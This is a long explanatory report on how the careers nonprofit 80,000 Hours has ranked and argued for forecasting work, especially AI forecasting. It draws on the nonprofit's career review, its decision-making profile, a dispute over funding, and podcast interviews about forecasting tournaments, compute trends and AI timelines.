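# 80,000 Hours' case for AI forecasting as a career

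## How forecasting entered 80,000 Hours' career advice

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free advice on how to do good with a career. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. It has recommended work on forecasting and decision making since 2018, and it relies on forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress when deciding what else to recommend. It has no page on AI forecasting as a career. An August 2026 copy of its site index lists one career review of forecasting in general, among several dozen reviews of other work. The case for AI forecasting as a job therefore has to come from that review, a profile of a related world problem, podcast interviews and the organisation's pages on AI.

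Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, but from about 2015 it moved towards research, advocacy and policy. In its strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45 and unusually able.

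That audience is large for a careers service. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and about 562,000 newsletter subscribers at year's end, on costs of roughly $10.4 million. It received 9,444 applications for advising that year, and its advisers held 1,317 calls. Most readers therefore never speak to an adviser. They get the advice from articles and lists, so a career's position on a list matters.

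Donors had given 80,000 Hours about £45 million by January 2026, according to its *Our donors*. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is also one of the six organisations that 80,000 Hours recommends to people who want to work in forecasting, and 80,000 Hours discloses the conflict of interest in a note.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks careers

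80,000 Hours starts by comparing world problems on their importance, how few people already work on them (neglectedness) and how much extra work would help (tractability). It then looks for the bottleneck that most holds back progress on a problem, and for careers that would relieve it. Finally, it considers personal fit, meaning how well a given person is likely to do in a career, which is often the most important factor.

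80,000 Hours' undated thread *Which career paths are highest-impact?* explains why it added founding organisations to its top ten paths and moved earning to give down. Funding for the top problems had grown, so money was no longer the main constraint, and 80,000 Hours judged that people able to start new projects had become scarcer than donations. To qualify, a path also had to be open to at least thirty or so people. The ranking assumed that the reader would fit every path equally well, which is unrealistic, and 80,000 Hours itself called it "sketchy".

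To produce these rankings, 80,000 Hours surveys subject experts and general advisers, according to its *Research process and principles*. One staff member, the "point person", gathers the answers and settles the organisation's position, with "no formula" for combining them. 80,000 Hours also grants that most of its outside advisers share its worldview, and that it would struggle to find out if that worldview were badly wrong.

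Arden Koehler, the website director and point person at the time, described the process in a reply on the EA Forum. Koehler started from the previous list, asked staff and advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues and then decided without a vote. 80,000 Hours had once published numerical scores for world problems, but dropped them because they did not drive its views and looked more precise than they were.

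One commenter under the same post found this awkward, because forecasters normally combine their judgements by formula, as does Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. The commenter suggested trying this on the career list to see whether the order changed, but conceded that there might be no research comparing formal with informal pooling when the forecasts are few. Koehler replied to a related suggestion, a weighted scoring model, that it might be worth another try with more research staff (there were two) but would probably still give a false sense of precision. A path's place on the list is thus the conclusion of a few informed people who have asked around, so a shift of one or two places means less than dropping off the list altogether, as forecasting did.

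### Four terms

Forecasting here means giving probabilities for future events that can later be checked against what happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that some company will build a commercially viable AI executive assistant by 2030. This question is adapted from 80,000 Hours' current problem profile, *Improving decision making in key institutions*.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy, since someone who says 50% before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about how any toss will land.

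A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011.

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. In 2026, for example, Zershaaneh Qureshi reported that some leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI would start to automate AI research that year, and a 60% chance that it would by the end of 2028.

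### The tenth path of 2018

Forecasting entered 80,000 Hours' list of top careers under another name. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*, a long article on the careers it thought could do the most good. A bibliographic record dates the article to 12 August. In its announcement on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours called it possibly the most important article it would publish that year.

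The article set out five broad categories of work that should offer something to almost any graduate, and then ten "priority paths". 80,000 Hours warned that these paths were extremely competitive, but said the right person could do an especially large amount of good in them. The list began with AI policy and strategy, followed by technical research on AI safety, grantmaking, jobs in effective altruist organisations, operations management, research into global priorities, work on biological risks, expertise on China, and earning to give in quantitative trading. The tenth path was "Decision-making psychology research and implementation".

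The word "forecasting" is missing from that title, and so is AI. The best guide to what the path covered is its later career review, 80,000 Hours' *Forecasting research and implementation*, where the work has two branches. One is research: inventing ways to improve judgement, and testing whether the existing ones work. Among the existing ones are

- calibration training, in which people practise giving probabilities and see how they score;
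- the Delphi method, in which a group answers the same questions over several rounds and moves towards agreement;
- Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

The other branch is putting the proven techniques into use, either by working inside a government or another important institution or by consulting for several. 80,000 Hours wants people to work on decisions such as whether to go to war, rather than on "nudges", the part of behavioural science that aims at small improvements in personal behaviour.

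Applying this description to the path as it stood in 2018 is an inference, but the path's source supports it. That source was 80,000 Hours' problem profile (a page assessing one world problem) on improving how institutions make decisions, first published on 25 September 2017 (80,000 Hours, 2017). In an edition last updated in 2023, its practical advice falls under four headings: test promising techniques more rigorously, do basic research to find new ones, get the best of them adopted in high-impact institutions, and direct more funding to the research. The first three together amount to "research and implementation".

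Jess Whittlestone wrote the profile, *Improving institutional decision-making* (2017). According to her speaker biography, she had a doctorate in behavioural science, had advised government on security and foreign policy, and had earlier played a key role in developing 80,000 Hours' coaching and research. She argued that present institutions look much like those that failed before the two world wars, while the worst disasters they now have to prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. Moss, Clayton and Green later quoted the profile's conclusion that the area was "among the most pressing problems to work on".

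80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017), the announcement that followed a few weeks later, opened with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies had judged it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took the phrase to mean near-certainty and acted on it, but it could just as well have meant 80% or 70%, and the latter would leave a 30% chance that the weapons did not exist. According to the announcement, nobody involved had properly thought through the probabilities or what would follow if the estimate was wrong.

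This example makes a good case for forecasting. If the analysts had written down a number, the people deciding on the war would have seen their doubt. But 80,000 Hours also gave a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. A number would have done much less good in that case, because officials who have settled on a war can press for "95%" as easily as for "highly probable". 80,000 Hours called the history contested and did not choose between the accounts. Which one is right matters a good deal to anyone choosing this career, because a better forecast is useful only if someone is still willing to change course because of it. The announcement partly allows for this by listing changing the incentives of big organisations among the things a person could work on.

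Whittlestone made the link to forecasting explicit in a talk at a London conference the same year. She said research suggests that calibration training and making explicit forecasts may lead to substantial improvements, and she also discussed her uncertainties about the whole line of work.

### Changes of name and rank since 2018

By October 2021, the path had its own review under a new title, *Forecasting and related research and implementation* (Todd, 2021). A podcast listing of 80,000 Hours' narrated articles dates it 19 October, and 80,000 Hours' topic archive on forecasting also lists a career review from that month. The new title no longer mentioned psychology and began with forecasting, which had previously been one technique among several.

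Forecasting's later rank is harder to establish because the evidence conflicts. On the prediction market Manifold, where users bet on future events, the question *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* lists eleven priority paths in force since December 2023, and forecasting is not among them. But a 2025 copy of 80,000 Hours' site archive still had "Forecasting research & implementation" under the heading "Top-recommended careers", and a September 2026 copy of the review still describes forecasting as "one of our priority paths".

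80,000 Hours' own lists support the Manifold page. In April 2024, the site's menu listed ten top paths and, below them, three "more promising paths". Forecasting was in neither group. By September 2025, the career reviews page ranked eleven paths, the same eleven as on Manifold, and listed forecasting without a rank in a second group, "Other high-impact career paths". The Manifold page is the only source for the starting date of December 2023.

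The 2025 archive seems to use outdated categories. The ten entries under its "Top-recommended" heading fit the top ten in the undated thread, which includes founding organisations, restores operations, adds a path on AI safety in China and drops earning to give. Information security and AI hardware are under "Sometimes-recommended careers", although both had been on the top list since at least April 2024. The archive is therefore poor evidence about 2025, but it suggests that forecasting remained listed after at least one post-2018 revision of the top ten. By April 2026, 80,000 Hours had reorganised the archive and placed forecasting under "Other topics", between "Donating effectively" and "Income".

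In 2026, after 80,000 Hours had made AI its main focus, it replaced its ranked list of ten or eleven career paths with a longer one. A June copy of *Top career paths* has 24 guides and again includes forecasting, with the line "Improve society's foresight on important issues." A place on this list is a weaker endorsement than a place on the shorter one would be. Six of the guides are labelled "Key bottleneck", including grantmaking, pandemic prevention and AI safety fieldbuilding (bringing more people into AI safety work). Forecasting doesn't have the label, but neither does technical research on AI safety, so its absence doesn't imply a low opinion of forecasting.

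The review's title changed again between April and June 2026, from "Forecasting and related research and implementation" to "Forecasting research and implementation". The text hardly changed between the April and September copies, except that the further reading gained two items on AI, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and a roundup of the year's AI timelines.

The review still calls forecasting a priority path, although 80,000 Hours' ranked lists of 2024 and 2025 left forecasting out and its 2026 page has no "priority paths" category. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated the sentence. Koehler wrote that 80,000 Hours more often adjusts its rankings without first redoing the articles, and that its way of announcing changes was not very systematic. The review gives this priority status as the reason 80,000 Hours is "especially excited" to offer one-on-one advice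 to people considering forecasting, so someone who applies because of that statement cannot tell whether the preference still holds.

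## The written case in the career review and the decision-making profile

80,000 Hours makes its written case for forecasting in a career review and a problem profile on decision making. The review is short and mostly describes the work. The profile, which 80,000 Hours adapted from Whittlestone's 2017 original, has most of the evidence and almost all the doubts. But the profile has less research behind it. 80,000 Hours labels it "shallow" and labels the investigation behind the review "medium-depth".

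### The argument and its evidence

80,000 Hours does not number its premises, but the argument has five:

1. In governments and other institutions, a handful of people make judgement calls on matters such as global catastrophic risks.
2. Human judgement is often biased, and these people don't always follow a good process.
3. Rigorous forecasting methods improve predictions of future events.
4. Better predictions lead to better decisions, which would help with almost every other problem.
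5. Few people work on this, so one more can make a difference.

80,000 Hours gives no source for the first premise, which hardly needs one. For the second, it cites a study in which Tetlock asked professionals, from the standpoint of 1988, how likely events such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev were over the next five years. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

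80,000 Hours supports the third premise mainly with Tetlock's tournaments, where the superforecasters' pooled forecasts tended to beat even the best individuals. The evidence for other methods is weaker. Most calibration training uses trivia questions, so it may not improve judgement at work. Researchers have tested few "structured analytic techniques", such as listing and checking one's key assumptions, against a control group.

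The fourth premise has the least support. In the review, 80,000 Hours links better predictions to better decisions with the words "by extension". In the profile, it says it doesn't know much about how far better forecasting would improve decisions in practice, especially in large institutions. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* found the same gap in the research. Tournaments have shown which methods raise accuracy, but not what the methods cost or how relevant they are to real decisions. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question precise enough to score, such as whether the euro will fall below $1.20 within a year, may have little bearing on the decisions a minister has to make.

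On the fifth premise, 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the interventions it is most excited about, "depending on how you count". The profile also covers corporate governance and voting reform, so probably fewer people work on forecasting alone. 80,000 Hours concedes that many more researchers and consultants work on decision making in general, and that this makes it unclear how neglected the whole problem is.

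### The jobs

A researcher would probably work in a behavioural science laboratory, and 80,000 Hours says this would very likely require a PhD in psychology or a related field. Someone working on implementation might join a government department, a foundation or a company building a risky technology, learn how the organisation makes decisions and what prevents change, and then try to improve things from inside.

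For consulting, 80,000 Hours suggests firms such as Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, and Hubbard Decision Research, which has done a lot of calibration training. But it warns in the profile that many such firms work mostly for corporate clients, so a job there may be more useful as practice than for its immediate effect. It also calls managing research programmes at the US intelligence agency that ran the tournament "a very promising opportunity" for the right person.

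A newcomer can begin with graduate study, or take a job in government and learn the science on the side. To judge their fit, readers should ask themselves whether they could

- get a job in a relevant area of government;
- influence choices within a bureaucracy;
- get into a relevant PhD programme at a top-30 school;
- contribute to the research, which means working alone for days and staying with a project for years.

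80,000 Hours does not ask whether the reader is good at forecasting. This makes sense for the two jobs it describes, since neither consists mainly of making forecasts. But a reader who does well on forecasting sites will find only two leads in the review: Good Judgment, which keeps a network of superforecasters to answer clients' questions, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

AI has a small part in the review. Along with nuclear security and biological risks, it is one of three risk areas where 80,000 Hours is especially keen to help people work. None of the fit questions concerns AI. Of the six recommended organisations, only AI Impacts specialises in forecasting AI progress, and it comes first because the list was originally alphabetical. The list omits Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

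The decision-making profile comes closer than the career review to making a case for AI forecasting. In it, 80,000 Hours proposes better surveys of AI experts, modelled on a standing panel of economists. 80,000 Hours uses forecasts of AI timelines in its own planning, and says that more and better ones would be highly valuable. It adds that some of the best interventions may be specific to one problem, "e.g. working on better forecasting of AI development". Neither document goes further towards recommending AI forecasting as work in its own right.

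None of this changed when 80,000 Hours retitled the review in 2026. Besides changing the title, it only added AI items to the reading list, updated Open Philanthropy's name to Coefficient Giving, and removed a duplicate link to an interview with Tetlock.

### Doubts about the case

80,000 Hours raises most of the obvious objections itself. Forecasters have done best on well-defined questions about the near future. According to 80,000 Hours, nobody has proved that people can reliably do much better than chance on questions that are complex or concern events more than a few years away, such as when, if ever, AI will transform the economy. It also says the methods may soon stop improving. It replies that the field is small and new enough for one more person to make a substantial difference. That gives people a reason to try, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

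Some evidence suggests that people can forecast accurately slightly further ahead. Paal describes a tournament that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment began in 2017, in which 1,375 people answered 240 geopolitical questions. The average forecast horizon was 521 days, about four times as long as in Tetlock's tournament. The best participants, who had no training and did not work in teams, earned almost the same standardised accuracy score as Tetlock's superforecasters had with their first forecasts.

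The problem may also be smaller for AI. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) that as AGI gets closer, the important questions become easier to state precisely and forecasters have better trends to extrapolate. But forecasters' record on AI has been disappointing so far. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, admitted in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI progress.

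Another doubt is that if forecasts are so useful, businesses should already be paying for them. 80,000 Hours allows that the slow growth of prediction markets might be evidence against the usefulness of forecasts. It answers that US gambling law has held the markets back, and that society's decisions are least adequate where the stakes are highest. The legal part of this answer is out of date. Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, put the volume of prediction markets at about $500 billion a year. He complained that the public got in return odds on every basketball player's statistics and on the price of bitcoin over the next five minutes.

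Prediction markets can evidently supply many forecasts, but only about things people like to bet on. FRI's chief executive argued that they give traders little incentive to answer long-range or low-probability questions or to share their reasoning. They also lack a good way to estimate the effects of a policy. These kinds of questions matter most for catastrophic risks, so other forecasting is still needed despite the success of commercial markets.

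Adoption is a harder problem, and 80,000 Hours calls it perhaps the main concern. Groups resist practices that take effort now and have abstract benefits later, especially when nobody rewards accuracy. 80,000 Hours replies that leaders may accept a method if they see that it serves their own goals. It also thinks overcoming bureaucratic barriers could matter more than inventing better techniques.

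The executive director of the Swift Centre, which does forecasting projects for governments and AI companies, describes these barriers in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. The director used to work at the British Treasury and says that some ministers could not read a graph properly, and that officials would probably send back advice containing a raw percentage as too technical. Senior officials often did not know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to a question they had not asked was of little use. The director thinks numbers help most when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 points apart.

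Paal thinks a main reason so few organisations adopt the methods is that they take time to learn and keep up. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle, since the Norwegian tournament cost less than six months of one researcher's work. Even so, US intelligence has not adopted the methods that won its own tournament. Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs have tried prediction markets, but most organisations that tried them stopped.

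All this supports 80,000 Hours' view that implementation is important, but anyone planning to do it for a living may struggle to find funding. The Swift Centre's director once had interest from the Bank of England and from the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials, but could not raise the money to run the workshops they wanted.

80,000 Hours' remaining doubt in the profile is whether people should instead work directly on a pressing problem. It gives the example of someone who thinks climate change is the world's most important problem. They could study the bias that makes people neglect long-term threats, but would probably do more good by researching ways to cut emissions or developing green technology. Better decision making applies to many problems, but 80,000 Hours concedes that this advantage counts for less if one problem is much more urgent than the others and the reader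 has a chance to work on it.

By this reasoning, the general case for forecasting weakened when 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus. The objection applies less to AI forecasting because that work is aimed at AI, but AI forecasting still competes with AI safety research and policy for the same people.

### The dispute over money and talent

Coefficient Giving, which also funds 80,000 Hours, made forecasting an official focus area in February 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy (Tereick, 2024, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*). A commenter on that post listed its largest forecasting grants: about $8 million for two platforms at the University of Maryland, $6.3 million to FRI, and $3 million to Metaculus, which had already received $5.5 million. 80,000 Hours also includes Metaculus in its list of recommended organisations.

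There is no sign that this money improved forecasting's place in the rankings. Two months after the funder announced its programme, forecasting was missing from 80,000 Hours' top paths. The funder, Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting projects may therefore get funding more easily if they concern AI.

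Abramovitch wanted effective altruists to stop funding forecasting altogether. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on it, much of that time as a hobby. He argued that forecasters cannot show they have improved decisions in the way that charities distributing malaria nets can show they have saved lives. The Swift Centre's director corrected his claim that the centre had received millions in grants, since it had not and earned most of its income from clients. But the director agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, namely platforms and research.

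FRI's chief executive replied that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but could share few details. In the clearest public example, Coefficient Giving launched a call for proposals on AI benchmarks partly because of an FRI tournament. Coefficient Giving was already paying for FRI's work, so this is weak evidence that forecasts can persuade anyone less sympathetic.

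Lifland has argued that a forecast is valuable to the extent that it affects an important decision. For that to happen, someone must write a question whose answer could change the decision, the forecasts must be accurate and trusted, and the people in charge must be willing to use them. Commenting on Tereick's announcement, he judged most of the funder's forecasting grants much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He also guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers would become superforecasters if they put in the time. If so, forecasting talent is fairly common among people who could do AI safety work, and a career in forecasting would take them away from it.

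Oliver Habryka argued the opposite in the same discussion, guessing that work on AI timelines had shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. The two views are compatible because Lifland was judging forecasting platforms and tournaments, and left out grants that were more about AI, such as those to Epoch AI. Gooen, who discussed the question with Lifland on a podcast, noted that people disagree about the importance of forecasting partly because it is unclear what counts as forecasting.

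One critic of FRI's defence wrote that the defence would be "mostly empty" without the parts about AI, and that forecasting should therefore compete for money with other AI safety work. FRI's chief executive largely accepted this, because most of FRI's funding had gone to projects on AI or on automating forecasting. On the public evidence, then, the best examples of forecasts changing decisions come from AI, which gets only a few lines in the career review.

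### Full-time or part-time

People can also forecast without making a career of it. In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a list on his blog Cold Takes of jobs that could help the world cope with advanced AI. He included forecasting "to get a better handle on what's coming". He gave a strong forecasting record as the requirement and added that people can do this work part-time, which he didn't say of any other job on the list. Forecasting is therefore an exception to the list's main idea, that people are far better at their jobs than at anything else.

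The little evidence on hours supports Karnofsky. In the Norwegian tournament, the best forecasters spent an average of 1.83 minutes on each question, against 1.32 minutes for all participants, though Paal doubts that these figures include research. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up a 2026 survey in which hundreds of people predicted AI progress, and guessed that his helpers spent 20 to 60 hours in total. Even though the survey took so little time, he found the decision to run it borderline.

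AI may soon do much of the work of answering forecasting questions. FRI's chief executive expects it to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and reported that on recent trends AI would match the best human forecasters in roughly a year. Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning.

For full-time work, Lifland is much more excited about projects like *AI 2027*, which take deep thought and are valuable mainly because they offer new ways of looking at a problem, and he changed his own work accordingly. Someone curious about AI forecasting can find out how accurate they are by answering questions in the evenings. But a good score is only weak evidence that they would be good at designing studies, writing long analyses or persuading a government department to change its habits.

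## What the podcast interviews with forecasters add

Between 2017 and 2026, 80,000 Hours interviewed four people on its podcast who had made or studied forecasts for a living: Tetlock, Danny Hernandez, Ajeya Cotra and Ezra Karger. Three of them worked on forecasts of AI. The career review recommends some of these interviews as further reading. The interviews cover how people get such jobs in more detail than the review does.

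### What made the tournament forecasts accurate

The tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won ran until 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events more than a month away. A typical question was whether Greece would leave the euro. 80,000 Hours says in its summary of the first interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* (2017), that the project's methods beat thousands of people in the intelligence services who had access to classified information.

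The organisers graded forecasts with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09, and someone who gave 95% to an event that didn't scores about 0.90. Lower scores are better, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

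In the second interview, in 2019, the host Rob Wiblin read out some old figures from the project's website on what had raised accuracy. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that they were roughly right, but called them "stylized facts". The gains are measured against the plain average of ordinary forecasters:

- about 40% from finding the best forecasters and putting them in teams together;
- about 10% from training;
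- about 10% from having ordinary forecasters work in teams;
- about 25% from algorithms that combine the forecasts.

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Tetlock also warned that his team was trying to win rather than run a clean experiment. It used everything it thought might work, and nobody can say for certain which parts did. For instance, the training raised accuracy by 6–12% in each of the four years, but it covered base rates, updating and searching for information as well as calibration.

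Among other adjustments, the algorithms made the group's forecast more extreme than the average of its members' forecasts. In the 2017 interview, Tetlock imagined a president whose advisers all put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at 70%. If they had all read the same report, the president should also be about 70% sure. But if one relied on satellite images, another on informants and a third on broken codes, each has evidence that the others lack, so the president should be more than 70% sure. Tetlock said in 2019 that the method had always made him nervous, and that it could fail badly in a more volatile period.

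The best predictor of who became a superforecaster was how often a person made small changes to their forecasts. In his book, Tetlock rated a commitment to updating and self-improvement as about three times as predictive as intelligence, but he told Wiblin that the comparison was unfair because nearly all the participants were clever. Selection produced the largest gain and training a much smaller one, so a course will probably be of limited help to someone who hopes to become a superforecaster through practice.

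### Where Tetlock thinks the skill runs out

When Wiblin asked which of his findings was most likely to be wrong, Tetlock said he wasn't sure there were any superforecasters at moments of sharp historical change. Almost nobody in 1910 foresaw a war on the scale of the First World War. Tetlock expected superforecasters to have a small and shrinking advantage five to ten years ahead, and to do poorly a generation ahead. He compared history to a pack of cards, which loses its original order after about seven shuffles. It is an open question how quickly events make the world unpredictable.

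Rare disasters are another problem, because the tournaments mainly rewarded people for judging events with a probability between 5% and 95%. Forecasters gained almost nothing by distinguishing a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a billion. Researchers can still check such forecasts for consistency. For example, someone who thinks they are more likely to die in a car crash than in any kind of accident has made a mistake, whatever the true figures are.

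Wiblin put to Tetlock a counterargument from the philosopher Nick Beckstead that superforecasters do better on almost every subject tested, so it is natural to assume they would also do better over decades. Tetlock agreed that their range was remarkable, since they forecast Arctic sea ice, Colombian drug gangs and bond yields, and nobody is an expert on more than one or two of those. But he still thought chance would eventually outweigh their skill.

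Wiblin also suggested that people might forecast computing power decades ahead, even if the date of transformative AI is very hard to predict. Tetlock agreed only that this was true "for some things". In his introduction, Wiblin had gone further, saying Tetlock's lessons "give us as good a shot as possible" at sensible estimates of when AI will gain new abilities. Tetlock had doubts about how well forecasting skill transfers even between easier subjects. In 2017 he said calibration training carries over only modestly from one field to another, and advised people to practise on the questions they care about.

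In its show notes for the 2019 episode, 80,000 Hours promised to say what jobs would let people work professionally on improving institutional decisions, but the conversation contains little on this. Wiblin said the decision-making profile had few success stories besides Tetlock's own, and asked him for other people whose careers listeners could copy. Tetlock named no individual. He said progress depended on who was in charge, and listed some organisations that try to base recommendations on probabilities, including the Gates Foundation, parts of US intelligence and some central banks.

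He explained more fully why such jobs are scarce. An analyst who had spent 40 years becoming the government's leading authority on China would have good reason to oppose a tournament showing that 25-year-olds predict Chinese politics better. Forecasting therefore attracts people with little status to lose, many of them from economics, finance, engineering and programming. As a result, the people keenest to forecast can seldom get an institution to listen.

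Tetlock thought in 2019 that geopolitical analysts would keep their jobs longer than bank loan officers, because machine learning had too little data on wars and negotiations. That prediction now looks much less safe, given FRI's forecast for AI. His suggestion for new research may hold up better. He wanted tournaments that reward people for inventing good questions as well as answering them, so that the answers to a set of short-term questions could show whether the world is heading towards, say, nuclear war or AI that disrupts labour markets.

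### Forecasting AI from measured trends

Hernandez began as a data scientist at Twitch, a video game streaming site. After reading Tetlock and Douglas Hubbard, he started asking colleagues how likely they thought a new feature was to raise revenue by the amount they claimed. Koehler interviewed him for *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

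At Twitch, Hernandez spent a day building a calibration quiz from the company's own figures instead of trivia. About 100 of the roughly 1,000 staff took it within a day, and 97% said they would recommend it to a colleague. He gave no figures on whether their later forecasts or decisions improved. He claimed only that the quiz made people who had been uninterested in forecasting fairly comfortable with it.

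Koehler asked why businesses had been so slow to adopt forecasting. Hernandez blamed the experience of starting, in which people make a forecast, worry about being wrong and then wait a long time to find out. Someone forecasting only their own projects might need two years to learn that they are overconfident, though a quiz can show them this in a few hours.

He then helped Open Philanthropy with calibration training, and people there suggested that forecasting AI would be especially valuable work for him. He compared it with spreading forecasting through the business world and concluded that AI forecasting was both easier to make progress on and more important. This is the closest any of these interviews comes to a direct argument for AI forecasting as a career, though it is the guest's argument and is about his own skills and opportunities.

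At OpenAI, Hernandez joined the Foresight team, which studied trends in machine learning. With Dario Amodei, he measured how much computation developers had used to train the largest AI systems. That amount grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, or 300,000-fold in total. Before 2012 it had doubled roughly every two years, a rate that would have produced only an eightfold increase from 2012 to 2018.

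Researchers had more compute and had also learned to use it better. To measure this improvement, Hernandez worked out how much compute later systems needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, on the same data. By 2018 they needed 25 times less, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Multiplying this gain by the growth in compute gives a rise in "effective compute" of about 7.5 million times in six years. Hernandez considered this an underestimate because it leaves out the gain when a new method first makes something possible.

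He called the growth in compute a modest reason to expect faster progress, and said people with different starting assumptions could reasonably draw different conclusions from it. He could not tell from the measurements when AI would transform the world, but he saw clearer lessons for other decisions. For example, he thought governments should give academics more compute, because universities were falling too far behind companies to check the companies' research.

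Hernandez also recommended finding the "decision boundary" before arguing over a forecast. If a government would take the same precautions at 1% as at 5%, its advisers don't need to settle which figure is right. He admired Allan Dafoe, who had decided in advance to start working on AI policy once a computer mastered the board game Go. A rule like this makes a forecast useful for career decisions because it stops people from explaining away the evidence.

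Nobody had advertised Hernandez's job at OpenAI. He met someone there and talked to them more and more often until they became his manager. He advised newcomers to ask an expert what to learn over the next three months, then return with something the expert would find interesting. The Foresight team was hiring research engineers who could run machine-learning experiments. Three of its members were physicists, one of whom had become keen to apply after hearing an 80,000 Hours podcast. Hernandez later worked at Anthropic and turned to alignment research, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

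### Putting a date on transformative AI

Cotra's best-known forecast began as a question about how Open Philanthropy should spend its money. Based on conversations with technical advisers, Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within 20 years. By early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning to give away much more money and wanted a firmer estimate. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI timelines had seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could change where the money went.

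Her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*, uses the brain as a guide to how much computation such a system would need. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. A central guess is about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra used several comparisons, or "anchors". One is the computation a brain does while a person grows up: 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 10²⁴. Another is all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them are estimates for a neural network about as powerful as a brain, based on how much training existing networks need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible she found it.
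3. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how quickly hardware will get cheaper and how much developers will be willing to spend.
4. For each future year, work out the probability that developers can afford enough computation. This gives a range of dates with a probability for each.

The middle of Cotra's range was around 2050. The result depends heavily on the third step, where she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Hernandez had measured a faster rate for image recognition, with a halving every 16 months. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every 16 months cuts it about 180-fold. One cautious assumption can therefore make a careful model's forecast wrong by years.

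In 2022 Cotra changed her middle estimate for transformative AI to about 2040. In her 2026 interview she told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely on a computer. This is a different milestone, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but she clearly expects powerful AI much sooner than she did in 2020.

She also described a panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed them, they retreated to a much weaker definition of AGI. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is of little use for planning a career if the forecasters haven't agreed on what counts as AGI.

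The purpose of this work has also changed. In a question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Cotra (2021) agreed that the difference between a 2032 and a 2050 timeline mattered a lot and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, though it might matter surprisingly little to many individuals. By 2026, the main dispute she discussed with Wiblin was about what happens after AGI arrives. Some informed people think it will add 0.3 percentage points to economic growth, while others think the economy will grow by more than 1,000% a year at its peak, and hearing each other's arguments hasn't changed either group's mind.

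Cotra wants to collect evidence that could show early which camp is right, especially evidence on how much AI speeds up software development and AI research. Her example was a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. She didn't expect the slowdown to last, but was glad that someone had begun to compare benchmark scores with performance in real work. This kind of measurement is closer to what Hernandez did than to answering tournament questions.

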